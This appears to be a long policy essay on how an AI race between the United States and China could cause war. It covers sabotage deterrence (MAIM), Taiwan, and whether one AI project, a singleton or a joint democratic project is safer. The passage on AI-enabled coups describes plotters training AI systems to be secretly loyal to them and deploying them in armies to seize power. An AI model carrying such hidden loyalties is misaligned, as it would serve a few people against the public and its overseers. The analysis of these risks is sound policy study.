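Another reason for war in Fearon's article is that states have private information about their strength and a motive to bluff. Suppose each state in the example above believes it has a 75 percent chance of winning. At least one of them must be wrong, but each expects 75 − 20 = 55 points from war. No division of 100 points can give both states 55, so they fight.

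AI makes it easier for governments to misjudge each other's strength. They can count missile silos by satellite, but they can't assess AI models that way. Rendall and colleagues note that even tests of the models are imprecise, so two governments could examine the same models and disagree about who is ahead.

Cyberattacks make the problem worse. If China had secretly disabled part of the American command system, it couldn't say so during a crisis without giving the Americans a chance to repair the damage. Both governments would then take a hard line, because the Americans would believe their weapons worked and China would know some of them didn't.

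In another chapter of the same volume, Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, suggests several ways to reduce this uncertainty. Governments could tell each other before major models come out, let their safety researchers work together, and arrange visits to research facilities. They could also report how many AI chips they have. That would help each side judge the other's capabilities, though it wouldn't reveal the hidden cyberattack, which works only while it stays secret.

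### Crises at machine speed

Brundage also warns of a "flash war", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other so quickly that people can't stop the fighting in time. He compares it to the "flash crash" of 2010, when American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. The damage from a missile strike launched on a false alarm couldn't be reversed like that.

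An American AI system might interpret a Chinese exercise as preparation for an attack and move its drones closer. A Chinese system might interpret the drones as an attack and jam American satellites, and the American system might then treat the jamming as confirmation that China was attacking. Each response could be reasonable given the information the system had. If the exchange took forty seconds, a hotline between the two presidents would be of little use.

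A race increases the danger because neither army wants to be slower. Brundage expects the disadvantage of being more cautious than other states to become intolerable. Rendall and colleagues add that weaker states losing ground may be especially tempted to automate nuclear decisions, as the Soviet Union partly did with Dead Hand.

AI could also make better decisions than frightened people do, but Rendall and colleagues list several reasons not to count on this. Military AI may repeat the prejudices in its training data, an enemy may be able to trick it, and officials under pressure may trust it too much. Rendall and colleagues cite the strategist Kenneth Payne, who thinks an AI programmed to assume that everyone acts rationally might have made mistakes in the Cuban missile crisis that American and Soviet officials avoided.

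The American and Chinese understandings about human control of military decisions address this danger. But a person who has ten seconds to approve a machine's recommendation isn't really in control, so building in delays would help more. The two governments could, for instance, forbid their automated systems to attack anything on the other's territory, whatever the systems detect. A slower system might lose the first exchange, so each army will want proof that the other's system is slow too.

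### Taiwan

Taiwan could be the most likely place for a war between the United States and China even if nobody were building advanced AI. China claims the island, and the United States deliberately leaves unclear whether it would fight to defend Taiwan. Taiwan also makes most of the world's advanced chips, including the AI chips that Nvidia designs. Rendall and colleagues argue that an AI race would therefore make a crisis over Taiwan more likely to turn into a war.

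Export controls that keep China from buying the best Taiwanese chips also reduce what it would lose if the factories stopped, while American companies would lose their main supplier. A Chinese government desperate to slow American AI might come to see a blockade of Taiwan as a way to do it, and the United States would have more reason to fight for the island.

But an attack on Taiwan would be a poor way to win a race that was nearly over. American companies could keep using the chips already in their data centres, and China could not easily run the captured factories, which depend on specialised staff and ASML's machines. Taiwan's factories matter more in a race that lasts many years.

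Building chip factories in other countries would reduce the danger that China attacks Taiwan to hurt American AI. But it might also make the United States less willing to defend Taiwan, which could tempt China to invade for reasons that predate the AI race.

A war over Taiwan could also spread to AI projects elsewhere. Delaney points out that attacks on data centres in the United States would seem less outlandish once the country was already fighting China.

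### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang agree that states would want to attack a rival's superintelligence project, but think the threat of attack could keep the peace. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang was then the head of Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they propose "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", or MAIM. If each state can sabotage the other's project, neither can expect a bid for dominance to succeed. A state that felt threatened would begin with covert sabotage, then launch open cyberattacks, then bomb data centres before attacking anything else.

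MAIM takes its name from mutual assured destruction, but it threatens to stop a project before it is finished, whereas nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack that has already happened. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) compares MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran from getting nuclear weapons.

MAIM depends on four conditions. Each state must be able to see what the other is building, and both must know roughly what would provoke sabotage. The attacker must be able to reach its targets, and the victim must not respond by starting a much larger war.

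Hendrycks proposes to draw the line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research without people. In *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, David Abecassis objects that this leaves almost no time to respond. He also expects AI to take over research gradually, so no single step would seem worth a war. Companies already use AI agents to write much of their code, and models that are better at programming are also better at AI research.

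Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from a recursion to superintelligence at months or years. They also argue that a vague line can still deter. American generals have suggested they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without saying how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested them by taking down the power grid. The argument is fair, but a vague line is better at deterring a single dramatic act than at deterring a company from improving its models a little every month.

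Knowing how far a rival has progressed is even harder. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr of RAND doubts that such intelligence would ever be good enough to justify starting a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest that the threat of sabotage could force a rival to accept inspections. But as MIRI's Abecassis says, this is circular, since a state needs the inspections to know when to carry out its threat. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that security at AI companies is so lax that foreign spies can learn a great deal without inspections. This argument was more convincing before the companies began tightening security in 2026.

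The objection about targets is largely that attacks might not stop a rival's AI project in practice. A developer whose training run goes wrong can restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, a computer worm built to wreck Iranian centrifuges, probably damaged only about 11 percent of the machines it could have hit. Mazarr says that neither the United States nor China could strike hundreds of AI-related targets in the other without nuclear weapons. Abecassis has taken part in war games in which sabotage by the two countries slowed both sides' AI projects but never stopped them.

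Hendrycks and Khoja point out that frontier data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily, and that the chip supply chain is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years. In their argument, sabotage only has to work until states can agree on something better. Data centres have already become military targets. In March 2026, Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain. But attacking an American company's data centres in the Gulf is much less provocative than attacking data centres in Virginia.

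In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Delaney think the biggest problem with sabotage is how the victim might respond. The 2018 American nuclear policy allowed a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack, so a Chinese attempt to sabotage an American project could start a nuclear war. China might prefer to risk American domination instead. This weakens Hendrycks and Khoja's example of the power grid, because the same vague threat that protects the grid would protect the data centres.

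*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025) makes a simpler objection. A state that gives in to a threat of sabotage loses its project, which is also what happens if the sabotage succeeds. If the project is worth 100 points and sabotage has a 70 percent chance of stopping it, continuing is worth 30 points on average, while giving up is worth nothing. The threat works only if successful sabotage would also do other damage worth more than about 43 points, or if the rival offers something in return for stopping.

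Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might continue despite the threat. They think the threat would still push it towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection, and that its rivals could tell what it wanted from its refusal to negotiate. They also say that many objections to MAIM are really objections to racing, because states will be tempted to sabotage each other whether or not anyone has a theory about it. This is their best argument, and it supports discussing red lines in advance, but it doesn't show that the threats would keep the peace.

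Delaney estimates the chance that MAIM will slow American AI by at least six months:

- There is a 70 percent chance that China will expect an American superintelligence to leave it almost powerless.
- If so, there is a 60 percent chance that China will do serious damage to American AI projects.
- If it does, there is a 60 percent chance that the United States will back down.

Multiplying these gives about 25 percent. The individual figures are guesses, but they show that someone can think each step is more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion. A six-month delay would also use up most of the current American lead.

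A supporter of MAIM might build data centres far from cities, where an attack would kill fewer people, and keep their computer security slightly below the highest level, so that a worried rival could use hackers instead of missiles. Someone who wants the United States to win the race would make them as secure as possible. Aschenbrenner's secure government site could therefore prevent theft but make a physical attack more likely.

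Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Foreign governments can see factories and data centres more easily than they can judge a model's research ability, and they would have years to respond. But the states would have to give up many of AI's benefits, and a threat to bomb a data centre that might only be running chatbots would be hard to believe.

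### Would faster progress be safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps argues in the RAND volume that the most dangerous time is before AGI arrives, when governments know something important is coming but can't tell how close their rivals are. She compares it to the years from 1945 to 1962, when the Americans and Soviets understood each other poorly and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. If AI developed faster, and governments could watch each other's progress, this period would be shorter.

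Kreps also thinks AGI could prevent wars. A government considering a blockade could use it to predict how the other side would interpret the move and where the conflict might spread. Rival states could keep their own systems but agree on common assumptions and ways of testing them. If both sides' systems predicted that a blockade would lead to a nuclear crisis, both might look for an alternative.

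Her argument depends heavily on openness. She assumes that governments will be able to see test results and the scale of each other's training runs, and admits that a state that shows its progress may lose out to one that doesn't. A race gives both states more reason to hide this information. A faster race may therefore shorten the uncertain period but increase the uncertainty during it.

More information could also make a preventive attack more likely. In the earlier example, a rival that sees a 30 percent chance of being dominated will wait if it would lose 20 points by going to war. If an accurate forecast convinces it that the chance is 90 percent, it will attack. Kreps's proposal would help when governments overestimate the danger, but not when they underestimate it.

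In "Unbridled AI Competition Invites Disaster", Brundage argues that speed is the problem. After 1945, governments had years to develop the ideas, treaties and habits that made nuclear weapons less likely to cause a war, and they set up a hotline only after the Cuban missile crisis frightened them. He thinks AI could change the strategic situation in weeks or months. He wants shared safety and security standards, ways to verify them, and incentives to join in place before a crisis.

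The two essays disagree partly because they assume very different timetables. Kreps expects full AGI in 15 to 30 years, so on her timetable, going faster might mean ten years of uncertainty instead of thirty. Brundage predicts that by the end of 2027, AI will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. On that timetable, officials already have too little time to negotiate, and going faster would leave them even less. Progress in 2025 and 2026 makes Brundage's timetable more plausible than Kreps's, though perhaps not his exact date.

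### Does a larger lead make war less likely?

A larger lead gives the leader more time for safety work, but it can also give the rival a stronger reason to attack. In the earlier example, the rival attacks because it expects the leader's chance of winning a war to rise from 50 to 95 percent. If the rival expected a rise to only 60 percent, it could hope for a deal worth about 40 points, more than the 30 it would get by fighting. Delaney similarly argues that China has little reason to attack American projects while it thinks it can catch up.

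At the other extreme, a leader might already be so far ahead that its rival couldn't hurt it, so an attack would be pointless. A lead is most dangerous between these extremes, when the rival expects to become helpless soon but can still do serious damage. A nuclear-armed state might stay in that position for a long time, because even a huge lead in AI may not remove its ability to retaliate.

The pace of AI progress matters as much as the length of a country's lead. China has been about seven months behind the United States for years without attacking anyone, but the same gap could seem intolerable to China at the start of an intelligence explosion. If the United States wanted to keep its lead without frightening China, it would do better to slow the explosion than to rush through it.

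Russia may be harder to reassure than China because it can't expect to catch up in AI. Delaney thinks Russia therefore has more reason than China to sabotage American AI. Hendrycks and Khoja say that a state in this position might prefer war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. An agreement between the United States and China to build superintelligence slowly together would not reassure Russia unless Russia also benefited.

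## Whether one controller is safer than several

A government that merged its AI companies would end the race among them, and a state that disarmed all its rivals would end the race among states, but either would leave fewer people able to say no to whoever is in control. Four dangers matter in comparing one controller with several: losing control of AI, war between great powers, misuse by small groups such as terrorists, and tyranny, in which a few people use AI to rule everyone else without their consent. An arrangement that reduces one may increase another.

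### Merging one country's companies

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a self-described rough note, compares a single American-led project with several competing ones. It tentatively concludes that merging the projects would do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, and argues that nobody should be very confident that merging would be good. It also argues that a merger isn't inevitable. Rising costs may leave fewer companies, but if AI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two companies can split the revenue and both survive.

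A merger would stop OpenAI, Anthropic and Google from racing one another. The gain might be smaller than it seems, because teams inside the project could still compete and regulation could also restrain separate companies. Competition can also make companies safer, because each has a motive to look for flaws in the others' systems and to publish safety research to look responsible. The researchers who found the jailbreak in Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 worked for Amazon, which invests in Anthropic but also builds its own models.

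A single project would have to employ its own critics. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends specialised auditors and a team, separate from the people who manage the risks, that estimates the chance of catastrophe at each stage of development. Such a team might know far more than any outsider. But a director who disliked the team's estimate could replace the team, whereas OpenAI can't replace critics who work at Anthropic.

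The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. According to the Institute for Progress's figures, each doubling of computing power adds a little over three months to a lead. If three equally large American companies pooled their chips, the merged project would have three times as many as each company had before, or about 1.6 doublings. That would extend a seven-month lead by about five months, to about a year. Forethought notes that speeding up could allow the United States to slow down later, when the most dangerous systems arrive.

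The five-month estimate is optimistic, because a government project might be more bureaucratic and try fewer ideas. China could also merge its own companies, which might cancel the gain and bring both countries closer to superintelligence. Or it might try to slow the Americans down, for example by blockading Taiwan. And an American president who had merged the American companies to beat China would find it awkward to announce a pause.

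Merging AI projects might make theft harder, since the government would have fewer systems to guard and could guard them better. Suppose four companies each face a 10 percent chance of having their model weights stolen in a given year. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is about 34 percent, so a single project would be safer if its own risk were lower than that. Its risk could be higher, though, because a project that held the country's best AI would attract more serious attacks, and sooner. The government could also help separate companies protect themselves. Forethought expects China to try hardest to steal the weights, so it thinks a merger would do more to keep them from criminals and terrorists than from China.

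Small groups usually don't need to steal advanced AI, because companies sell access to it. When four companies sell access, the least careful one largely decides what a criminal can use, and merging them into one project would give that decision to the government. But Chinese open-weight models are only four to seven months behind the best models at hacking, so merging the American companies would delay most criminals by months. It might also deprive hospitals and banks of the AI they need to find their own weaknesses before attackers do.

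The strongest reason against merging AI companies into one project is the loss of checks on power. Nobody outside the project would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have little commercial reason to sell its best systems, so it could keep them for itself and the government. It would also work more closely with the White House than any of several companies could, if only because the president has limited time.

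A government could limit the project to initial training and safety tests, and let private companies adapt and sell its models. But the people in charge could reverse that policy, while competing companies have to sell their products to survive. Another approach would keep the companies separate but require the leading one to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. No rival could then fall very far behind.

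Forethought assumes that the government could regulate separate companies reasonably well, which looked more plausible in 2024 than it does now that Washington relies mostly on voluntary promises. Weak regulation supports merging less than it seems to, because the same government would run the merged project. Forethought also puts the chance of disaster from AI with the wrong goals below 10 percent. Someone who thinks the chance is 50 percent, and that competition causes much of the risk, could accept everything Forethought says about power and still prefer a merger.

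### When nobody can refuse an order

Rulers have always needed enough people to obey them. A president who wants to cancel an election needs soldiers to hold the streets and officials to run the ministries. In August 1991, hardliners who had seized power in Moscow wanted the KGB's Alpha unit to storm the Russian parliament. The unit's officers refused, and the coup collapsed within a day.

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove the protection provided by soldiers who can refuse orders, even in an established democracy. An army might sensibly replace its lorry drivers with AI, then its drone pilots, then its staff officers, because the AI is cheaper and better at each job. If all these systems take their orders from the head of state, he ends up with an army in which nobody can refuse an order.

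The plotters might instead work for the developer. They could train AI systems to be secretly loyal to them, sell those systems to the armed forces, and wait until enough were in service to seize power. Or a few officials and executives could keep the best AI to themselves and use its skill at planning, hacking and persuasion to gain power gradually, until they could act without anyone's permission.

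Davidson and his colleagues want developers to train AI to refuse to help with a coup, and outside experts to check it for hidden loyalties. They also want developers to share their best systems with several independent groups, so that no small group has exclusive use of them. They recommend that governments set rules for their own use of AI, supervise developers more closely, and buy the AI for critical systems from several suppliers. A merger would make buying from several suppliers impossible. Outside inspection also conflicts with the secrecy that protects model weights from theft, since every inspector is another person a spy could bribe.

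AI that refuses orders has already caused a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon. If the appeals court's ruling of September 2026 stands, a developer could lose its military customers for building in the kind of refusal that Davidson and his colleagues recommend. But an elected government has good reason to object if a company decides which lawful orders the army's software will follow. A law that listed the forbidden orders would be a better safeguard than a company's contract.

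It is uncertain whether AI will replace most soldiers and officials, and nobody has yet seen an AI-enabled coup, but history supports the claim that plotters need helpers. The argument is especially a problem for people who want their country to win the AI race. Katzke and Futerman point out that if superintelligence gives a state a decisive advantage over foreign armies, it gives whoever controls it the same advantage over everyone at home. An AI that could defeat the Chinese army could also defeat American soldiers who tried to defend Congress. Katzke and Futerman think that if nothing could restrain the people controlling such a system, the best outcome might be an enlightened despot.

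### One decision-maker for the world

The most complete monopoly would be a singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, describes it as able to prevent any threat to its own supremacy and to control the main features of its territory, such as taxes and borders. A singleton could be a world dictatorship, a democratic world republic, or a superintelligence that worked so discreetly that most people never noticed it.

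A singleton could solve problems that separate states can't. Two governments may both want to end an arms race and still fail because neither trusts the other, whereas a singleton could order the race to stop. It could also shut down a terrorist's laboratory in any country. Assadi argues more broadly, in *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, that competition can push the world into a future that almost nobody would choose, much as people took up farming under competitive pressure without anyone deciding that humanity should. A world government could prevent this, but Assadi thinks strong coordination among separate states could too, as could technology that made defence much easier than attack.

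The obvious objection is that a singleton might be bad. Bostrom writes that "all the eggs are in one basket". When an ordinary state becomes cruel or stagnant, its people can emigrate, its neighbours can overtake or invade it, and reformers can point to somewhere better. None of this would be possible under a bad singleton.

Suppose the world consists of five states with equal populations, each with an independent 20 percent chance of falling under a lasting tyranny. On average, a fifth of humanity will live under tyranny. If the five unite under one government with the same 20 percent chance, the average doesn't change. But the chance that everyone lives under tyranny rises from about 0.03 percent to 20 percent, leaving no free country to flee to.

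A good singleton could preserve different societies within it as a precaution, but they would exist only with its permission. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would form eventually. He also thought that surveillance and mind-control technology might make one permanent, which should alarm anyone who hopes to correct a world government's mistakes later.

### One dominant state

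A dominant state might let other countries keep their laws and elections, and intervene only when one of them tried to build a rival superintelligence. The case for American dominance rests mainly on a comparison with China. If one state is going to dominate, Aschenbrenner would prefer a country with courts, elections and a habit of tolerating disagreement to one run by the Chinese Communist Party.

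Amodei prefers a group of democracies. In a 2024 essay quoted by Katzke and Futerman, he called for them to use AI to gain "robust military superiority", which could lead to an "eternal 1991", a reference to the year the Soviet Union collapsed and left the United States without an equal. Katzke and Futerman agree that American dominance would be better than Chinese or Russian, provided that the United States remains a liberal democracy. They doubt it would remain one, because a state racing for superintelligence would build it quickly and secretly, without asking the public.

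Permanent American dominance of the kind that followed the Soviet collapse in 1991 would alarm China and Russia. A rival that expects permanent inferiority has the strongest reason to attack while it still can. The risk would therefore be highest just before one state secured its dominance and lowest afterward.

A single dominant power could also emerge without anyone planning it. William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar argue in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) that if the intelligence explosion is large enough, the first project to build AGI could turn into a world government. The project's board would choose the principles the AI followed and settle any question those principles left open. The board might soon command systems able to disarm other countries or stop them from building their own. A private company is less likely to get that far, because its own government would probably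 step in first.

MacAskill and Hadshar don't claim that this will happen, but they argue that the possibility makes it more important for the first project to answer to several democratic governments. If one government became authoritarian, the others could resist it. They also want the arrangement to be explicitly temporary and each country's share of the votes to be fixed, so that no country can gain votes by rapidly increasing its population, for instance by creating digital citizens.

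### Two rivals or many states

Other thinkers distrust any dominant power, however it governs itself. If several states are about equally strong, each can restrain the others. Kenneth Waltz argued in *Theory of International Politics* (1979) that two great powers are safer than many, because each knows whom to watch and neither depends much on allies. During more than forty years of Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union never declared war on each other. That supports Waltz, though nuclear weapons may be the main reason, and the Cuban missile crisis could easily have ended in war.

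During the Cold War, each superpower limited the other's reach abroad but did much less to restrain it at home. Soviet citizens lived under a dictatorship throughout, and a free rival mainly gave them somewhere to escape to. For AI, the greater problem is that a balance of power needs time to work. When the Soviet Union fell behind in the nuclear competition, it had years to respond. In an intelligence explosion, a rival with a seven-month lead might go from being the other's equal to ruling it in less than a year, unless the weaker one's nuclear weapons still protected it. Racing would also make both less careful.

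In 1964 Karl Deutsch and David Singer argued that having more great powers makes war less likely, because each can give less attention to any one enemy and find new partners when it quarrels with old ones. But five states form ten pairs that could go to war, while two states form only one. The chance of war between each pair would have to fall about tenfold for five states to be as safe as two. With more states, there are also more companies that could lose control of their AI, more places to steal it from, and more governments that would all have to sign any treaty.

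Chatham House, a London think tank, thinks the AI market may spread across more countries anyway. Governments increasingly fear depending on American or Chinese suppliers, and high military spending is helping places such as Ukraine, Israel and South Korea develop their own industries. The June 2026 export order, which cut off foreign users of Fable 5 overnight, gave such governments a concrete reason to worry. For many purposes, a cheaper model that is good enough would protect a country from this kind of disruption, but it wouldn't protect the country from a state with superintelligence. The world could have dozens of thriving AI industries while only two governments had systems that could threaten everyone else.

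### A joint project

States could also build the most powerful AI together, somewhat as the 1946 Acheson-Lilienthal report proposed putting uranium under an international authority. MacAskill sets out a detailed version in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He models it on Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global system of communications satellites.

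The founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would ban frontier training outside the project and hire existing companies to do the work. The United States would hold 52 percent of the votes, and most decisions would need only a simple majority. Decisions about the AI's basic principles, the release of its weights or its deployment would need two-thirds of the votes and two-thirds of the founders. The American government could therefore run the project from day to day and block any major decision, but would need at least five other founders to make one.

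The plan gives the smaller partners some physical protection as well. Half of the data centres would be outside the United States. Leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could shut down all the data centres. If the technology allowed it, the project would encrypt the weights and divide them among the founders, so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds.

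A multinational project like this might have a bigger lead than any single country, because it would combine its founders' money, talent and chip industries. It could use that lead to pause for months at a time. It might also be harder for a dictator to capture. If each of nine governments has an independent 10 percent chance of falling to a would-be autocrat, the chance that six or more fall is less than one in ten thousand. But the United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so an autocrat who took over the American government could make everyday decisions alone, and the chance of such a takeover is 10 percent on the same assumption. The danger therefore depends largely on whether everyday decisions include who can use the AI and for what.

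The switches might not deter an American president either. Once the United States had superintelligence, its partners would have to act very quickly, and shutting down the project might hand the lead to China. The partners might reasonably decide that an American seizure was the lesser evil. More partners would also mean more staff to vet and more places for spies to get in. MacAskill admits that extra bureaucracy could cause the project to fall behind or make dangerous mistakes, and he only tentatively considers the plan the best feasible option.

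Other designs have different weaknesses:

- The United Nations could run the project. This would be more legitimate and more likely to include China, but the Security Council might reach deadlock, and Washington would have to give up far more power.
- *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) combines an American-led allied project with an international agency that would inspect each country's rules. Countries without certified rules couldn't import advanced chips. That would put pressure on most of the world, but less on China as its own chips improved.
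- Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, would leave AI with companies and encourage people around the world to buy their shares, within rules set by a government. Bostrom calls this "basically the status quo", so it would need fewer new institutions. But a foreign shareholder would get dividends rather than protection, and the host government could still take over the company or cut off its exports.

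Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) includes a proposal for governments that haven't prepared. Once AI crossed agreed thresholds, the United States would pause frontier development for a month and invite other countries to draft treaties. Negotiations over the Baruch Plan failed after about three years, so a month seems far too short unless diplomats do most of the work beforehand.

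### Countries without a say

The nine founding countries in MacAskill's plan have less than a tenth of the world's population and do not include India, Brazil, Indonesia or Nigeria. He would encourage China to join later but doubts that the United States would accept it as a founder, and he leaves Taiwan out partly to make Chinese membership easier. He says the plan is unjust to most of the world's population, but fears that the realistic alternative is one country deciding everything.

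Forethought also defends the club of democracies by comparing how many people each arrangement represents. Replacing a single ruler with a hundred million voters multiplies that number by a hundred million, while extending the vote from a few hundred million people to all eight billion multiplies it by only about ten. This is a poor measure of fairness, because a Nigerian has no vote under either the dictator or the club of democracies, though it may be a sensible way to estimate how many moral views the project would represent.

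MacAskill and Hadshar also worry that a global democracy might choose authoritarian leaders. In a survey of 24 countries, 64 percent of respondents approved of being governed by a strongman or the armed forces, compared with 31 percent in the countries most likely to join their project. But 31 percent is still a worrying share for a project that might end up ruling the world. Respondents who want a strong leader of their own also haven't necessarily agreed to obey someone else's.

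Countries outside the project that stopped training frontier models would get cheap but limited access to its AI, a share of its equity and a promise that it wouldn't violate their sovereignty. But nothing would force a state to keep such a promise once it had become much stronger. The Netherlands can bargain because ASML makes machines that everyone needs, and Russia because it has nuclear weapons, but most of Africa and Latin America has nothing comparable to bargain with. Xi's offer to share AI with developing countries appeals to governments in these regions, whether or not he means it.

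### How long would it stay the same government?

Whether the United States or China holds a monopoly matters a great deal today. Anthropic sued the American government in 2026 and won part of its case. A Chinese company would be unlikely to do the same against China's army. The difference would be smaller for foreigners, who could not vote in either country, but a government that faces critics at home is more likely to hear about its mistakes abroad.

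The difference could shrink over time. A monopoly that lasted fifty years would span about twelve American presidential elections. If each election carried a 2 percent chance of bringing in someone who would use the AI to stay in power permanently, the chance of that happening at least once would be about 22 percent. At 5 percent per election, it would be 46 percent. The per-election percentages are invented, but they illustrate how a small repeated risk adds up. Germany's Weimar Republic lasted only 14 years, even though many people admired its constitution.

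Dictatorships have fallen in the past, but a dictator with superintelligence might not. The Soviet Union fell in 1991 despite having the world's largest nuclear arsenal, because nuclear weapons couldn't replace unwilling soldiers or run the ministries. AI might be able to do both. A democracy with an AI monopoly could become a dictatorship after any election, and voters couldn't remove that dictatorship at the next one. So even someone who completely trusts the present American government has a reason to want limits that a later president couldn't remove, such as partners who could actually switch the system off.

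### Comparing the arrangements

| Arrangement | Loss of control | War | Misuse by small groups | Tyranny |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project instead of several companies | Lower, unless it speeds up the foreign race (model) | Higher if it alarms a rival (judgement) | Lower for some months, until foreign models catch up (evidence) | Higher (judgement) |
| A singleton | Lower, but one failure affects everyone (judgement) | High while it forms, very low afterwards (judgement) | Lowest (judgement) | Highest, perhaps permanent (judgement) |
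| One dominant state | High during the race, lower afterwards (model) | High just before it wins, low afterwards (model) | Low if it polices other countries (judgement) | High (judgement) |
| Two rivals | High if they are close and hostile (model) | Serious, but avoidable (evidence) | Moderate (judgement) | Lower worldwide, but not within each state (evidence) |
| Many states | Usually higher than with two (model) | Disputed (judgement) | Highest (judgement) | Lowest worldwide (judgement) |
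| A joint project of democracies | Lower if it has a large lead (model) | Depends on what outsiders get (judgement) | Low (judgement) | Lower than under one state, if partners can stop the leader (judgement) |

The three entries marked "evidence" come from tests of how far Chinese models lag behind in hacking and from Cold War history, neither of which involves superintelligence. The entries marked "model" follow from the race models and Fearon's account of why states fight, and they could change with different assumptions about hostility, luck or the size of the lead.

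The tyranny column is based mostly on judgement. Past coups show that would-be dictators need helpers, but no historical case shows how long a dictator could last without them. The entries on misuse are nearly as uncertain, because they assume that a powerful government would use its control to stop terrorists and wouldn't lose the model weights to them.
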